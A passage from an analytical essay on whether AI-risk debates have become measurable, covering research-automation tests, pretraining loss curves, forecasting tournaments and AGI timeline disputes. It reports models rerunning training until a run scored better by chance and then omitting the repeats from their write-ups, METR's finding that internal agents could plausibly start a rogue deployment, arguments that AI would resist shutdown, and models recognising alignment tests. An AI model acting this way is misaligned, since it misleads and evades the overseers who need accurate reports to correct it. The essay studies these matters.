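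Owen and Bye (2026), two of the group's writers, also reported a test of the whole process in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each on specialized chips to invent a training method, and compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Newer models that already knew the human method still failed to match it, which suggests that the difficulty lay in carrying out ideas as well as in coming up with them.

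*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, gives similar evidence from two case studies. Agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected the results. One invention and two papers are a small sample, and the models are changing quickly.

Evidence from inside the companies would be more informative, but outsiders can seldom check it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation organization METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities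 are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### What a falling loss curve can show

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released data that companies usually keep secret. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text one piece at a time. For a text of *N* pieces,

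loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had tested on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct text rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and 17 percent a year after it.

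A break like this would be expected if AI had begun to speed up AI research, but it could have other causes. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled with pretraining for two years, solved the problem and then applied two years of human research all at once. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist explains a similar acceleration at Anthropic without assuming that AI sped up the research. OpenAI's scores on a general index of abilities began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason, and Anthropic's scores did the same in late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup, so Anthropic may have made the same change a year later.

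More data should help separate these explanations. If the rapid fall in loss came from a backlog of ideas, it should slow again once the backlog runs out. If AI is doing more of the research, the fall should continue or get steeper, though larger computers could also keep it going.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but says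 it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit on AI development.

Two broader indexes of ability do not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

These measurements provide evidence about the speed of takeoff, which both sides could only guess at in 2008. They provide much less evidence about whether one company would gain a decisive lead, the point on which Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most.

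### From unwanted goals to unwanted behavior

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently advanced system with almost any goal would try to avoid being switched off, keep its goal from being changed and acquire resources. A chess-playing robot, for example, would resist being switched off even if it did not value its own survival, because it would work out that it cannot win games while it is off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, adding that an extremely intelligent system could have a goal as pointless as making paper clips.

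Counting options gives a rough version of the argument. Suppose a machine can end up in any of 100 states, and being switched off leads to only one of them. If the machine is equally likely to be designed to prefer any of these states, it has a reason to stay on 99 times out of 100. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more careful theorems of this kind. But engineers do not choose goals at random, and a system meant to answer one question and then stop would rank stopping highly.

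The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun also argued that people want to dominate because of how they evolved, and that being intelligent does not by itself produce that desire. This is a good reply to films about robot uprisings, but it is weak against Omohundro's argument, which does not assume any desire to dominate. K. Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 that people could get the benefits of advanced AI from many systems with narrow tasks, much as he had earlier revised his proposal for nanotechnology to use factories of specialized machines instead of self-replicating ones. This might be safer, but companies have since built general agents because customers want them.

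Researchers can now test AI agents, so they increasingly ask how often models do things their developers did not want. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the first Frontier Risk Report, which is summarized in METR's *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

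Less dramatic behavior is easier to document. In Owen and Bye's experiment, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Their records show that they recognized this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up left out the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Owen and Bye could not tell whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior.

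Testers can count such behavior without settling whether a model "really" has goals, which removes a possible verbal dispute. But even if a model misbehaves in none of 3,000 independent tests, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as about one in a thousand, at the usual 95 percent confidence. At that rate, it would misbehave about a million times in a billion tasks. Recent models are also increasingly able to recognize alignment tests, often because the setting looks fake, so they may behave differently in real use.

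Omohundro and Bostrom were concerned with machines that could defeat attempts to stop them. Evidence of unwanted behavior in today's models makes part of their argument more plausible, since it shows that developers do not fully control what they train. It does not show that a much more capable system would consistently pursue one unwanted goal, or that people could not contain it.

### Whether AGI is near, and which harms come first

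In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two coauthors replied that the letter's warnings about future machines distracted from harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers. Two months later, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The argument over which danger should come first depended partly on how soon AGI would arrive, and people could not agree on what AGI was.

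Forecasters have tried to solve this by giving AGI a measurable definition. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90 percent of professionals on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labor.

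The institute asked when most panelists would agree that such a system existed, rather than when it would exist. This resembles the opinion poll that Turing thought absurd, except that the question included a definition. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this agreement would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Someone who gave both answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent.

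Others think the term itself misleads people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world as people gradually learned to use them. They reject the picture of AI as a separate, superintelligent species. They mean "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. Someone could accept the description but reject the prediction.

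The same month, Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team calls its disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". The team expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable enough to overcome the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that grew out of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, explains why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views.

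In November 2025 both teams nevertheless signed a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Some of the signatories had spent two days that July looking for near-term predictions they strongly disagreed on, and found none. The statement lists eleven points of agreement. Both teams thought AI systems might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

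Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team replaced "AGI" with "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Both teams consider AI a normal technology until such systems exist, and both say that things "would not be normal at all" if strong AGI arrived within a decade. They still disagree about whether it will. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building it would require long experience in the real world, which would limit how fast it could be developed. Three *AI 2027* authors gave median arrival dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, each two to four years later than that author's estimate when the scenario was published.

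These dates are at least fifteen years earlier than the expert panel's 2050. Different definitions probably do not explain the gap, since the panel's definition allows AGI to cost five times as much as a person, while strong AGI must cost less than a person. The two groups seem to disagree about what will happen, not only about terminology.

Events since the joint statement have not clearly favored either team. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at the longest tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time in real work at OpenAI and Google. The *AI 2027* scenario implied tasks more than 110 times as long. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone except AI company leaders had underestimated it. Both teams had thought AI would probably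 still be unable to discover new science on its own in early 2029. The proofs of famous conjectures in autumn 2026 already count against that expectation, at least in mathematics.

Researchers have also begun to put present and future harms on the same scale. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a panel of 272 experts, organized by researchers at MIT, who rated 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons. This makes the risks easier to compare, but a "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy. Someone who cares mainly about extinction would not treat these outcomes as equivalent, so the argument about priorities continues as an argument about what should count as a catastrophe.

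### Two groups that tried to persuade each other

The most careful attempt to settle the dispute about extinction from AI was an "adversarial collaboration" that the Forecasting Research Institute organized in April and May 2023. Rosenberg (2025) describes it in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics. The worried participants were experts, many of whom came through the funder, Open Philanthropy, or the effective altruism movement. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The two groups read, debated and forecast for eight weeks. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31.

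Skeptics and worried participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited growing public and political attention to AI as a reason, so even this small convergence was not entirely due to the debate.

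Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. The groups also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that AI could operate and copy itself without human help and resist attempts to shut it down. For a typical pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

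A good test can move two people's estimates in the same direction and still leave them further apart than before. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 30 percent if AI passes some test and 5 percent if it fails, while a skeptic puts it at 0.3 percent and 0.05 percent. Both think a catastrophe is six times as likely if AI passes. Yet their estimates end up almost 30 percentage points apart if it passes and about 5 points apart if it fails.

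The groups' estimates were closer for a wider range of harms, including very low human well-being, over the next thousand years. The skeptics' median estimate was 30 percent and the worried group's was 40 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon and how completely AI might harm humanity. The skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

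Participants' track records do not settle whom to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined an earlier project with 169 participants. On the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress more than experts had. This underestimate weakens the skeptics' case for expecting slow progress, but not their view that killing everyone would be hard.

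The institute has since begun using AI models as well as people to make forecasts. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard called AIRO, which reports the median forecast of four leading AI models. An AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's main accuracy test in July 2026. But that result is limited evidence about forecasts of an unprecedented event decades away, because researchers can score forecasts only once they know the outcomes.

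The forecasts are easy to confuse because they count different things:

| Forecast | What AI would have to cause | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, 2026 | An event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% by 2050 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
| AIRO, 2026 | Deaths of at least 10% of people | 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |
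| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse | 0.12% (skeptics) or 20% (worried) by 2100 |

A journalist could truthfully report that experts consider a major AI disaster likely, or that they consider an AI catastrophe very unlikely.

### Progress or evasion?

These reformulations are arguably progress because people's claims can now be publicly shown to be wrong. No experiment in 2008 could have done that to Hanson's or Yudkowsky's. Researchers can now find that a model fails to invent a training method, or that loss has started to fall faster, and forecasters have to explain their mistakes. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* turned the old claim about an explosion of AI abilities into forecasting questions. Narrower questions also showed how much *AI 2027* and its critics agreed on.

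The opposing argument is that researchers have answered easier questions and left the important one open, much as officials once studied nanoparticle toxicity instead of runaway replicators. The joint statement gives this argument some support, because if both teams expect much the same until 2029, most events before then cannot show which team is right about the years after.

Experts' forecasts support the same conclusion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people by 2050 at 1 percent if AI progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. The speed of progress clearly affects their estimates, but someone who learned that it would be rapid would still have to decide whether the right figure was 5 percent, far less or far more.

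A measurement makes progress on a dispute if it would change someone's mind about the original question; otherwise it evades the question. Measures of research automation meet this standard better than most. The *AI 2027* forecast depends on research automation, and Narayanan and Kapoor have written that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. A loss curve is less useful, because a skeptic can accept every point on it and still expect the same obstacles in the real world. Counts of misbehavior fall in between. Both teams already agree that current models are misaligned, but they disagree about whether control methods that work now would fail against much more capable systems.

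### Why the question about catastrophe will not dissolve

Some of these disputes, such as the one over whether AGI will exist by 2035, could still turn out to be verbal. A prediction that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 depends less on definitions. People might argue about whether AI was the main cause, but no choice of words would change how many people had died. The prediction would also remain true or false even if everyone lost interest in it.

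That does not guarantee a verdict on who estimated the risk correctly. Suppose 2100 comes without an existential catastrophe. The skeptics gave this outcome a probability of 99.88 percent and the worried group gave it 80 percent, so it favors the skeptics by a ratio of only

0.9988/0.80 ≈ 1.25

Someone who had trusted both groups equally would now favor the skeptics by only 56 to 44. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence for the worried group, but people might not survive to consider it.

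Governments and companies therefore have to choose what to do, even if that is nothing, before anyone has settled the question. Suppose a safety measure would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth. In a world of eight billion people, it would save 160 million lives on average if the risk is 20 percent, and nearly a million if it is 0.12 percent. Both figures justify cheap precautions, but they could lead to opposite decisions about a long halt to AI development, which might delay new medicines and other benefits.

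In their joint statement, the two teams already agree on several precautions: independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, governments that can track AI progress, and no autonomous AI control of critical systems. They also agree that rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, but disagree about how likely it is.

Some decisions have gone further. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that AI companies have agreed under a White House accord to establish safety standards. Pachocki has proposed that they set common limits based partly on loss. As Kaplan describes the plan, companies would promise not to cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring what AI does. They would have to choose those limits while researchers still disagree about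 why the loss curve bent.
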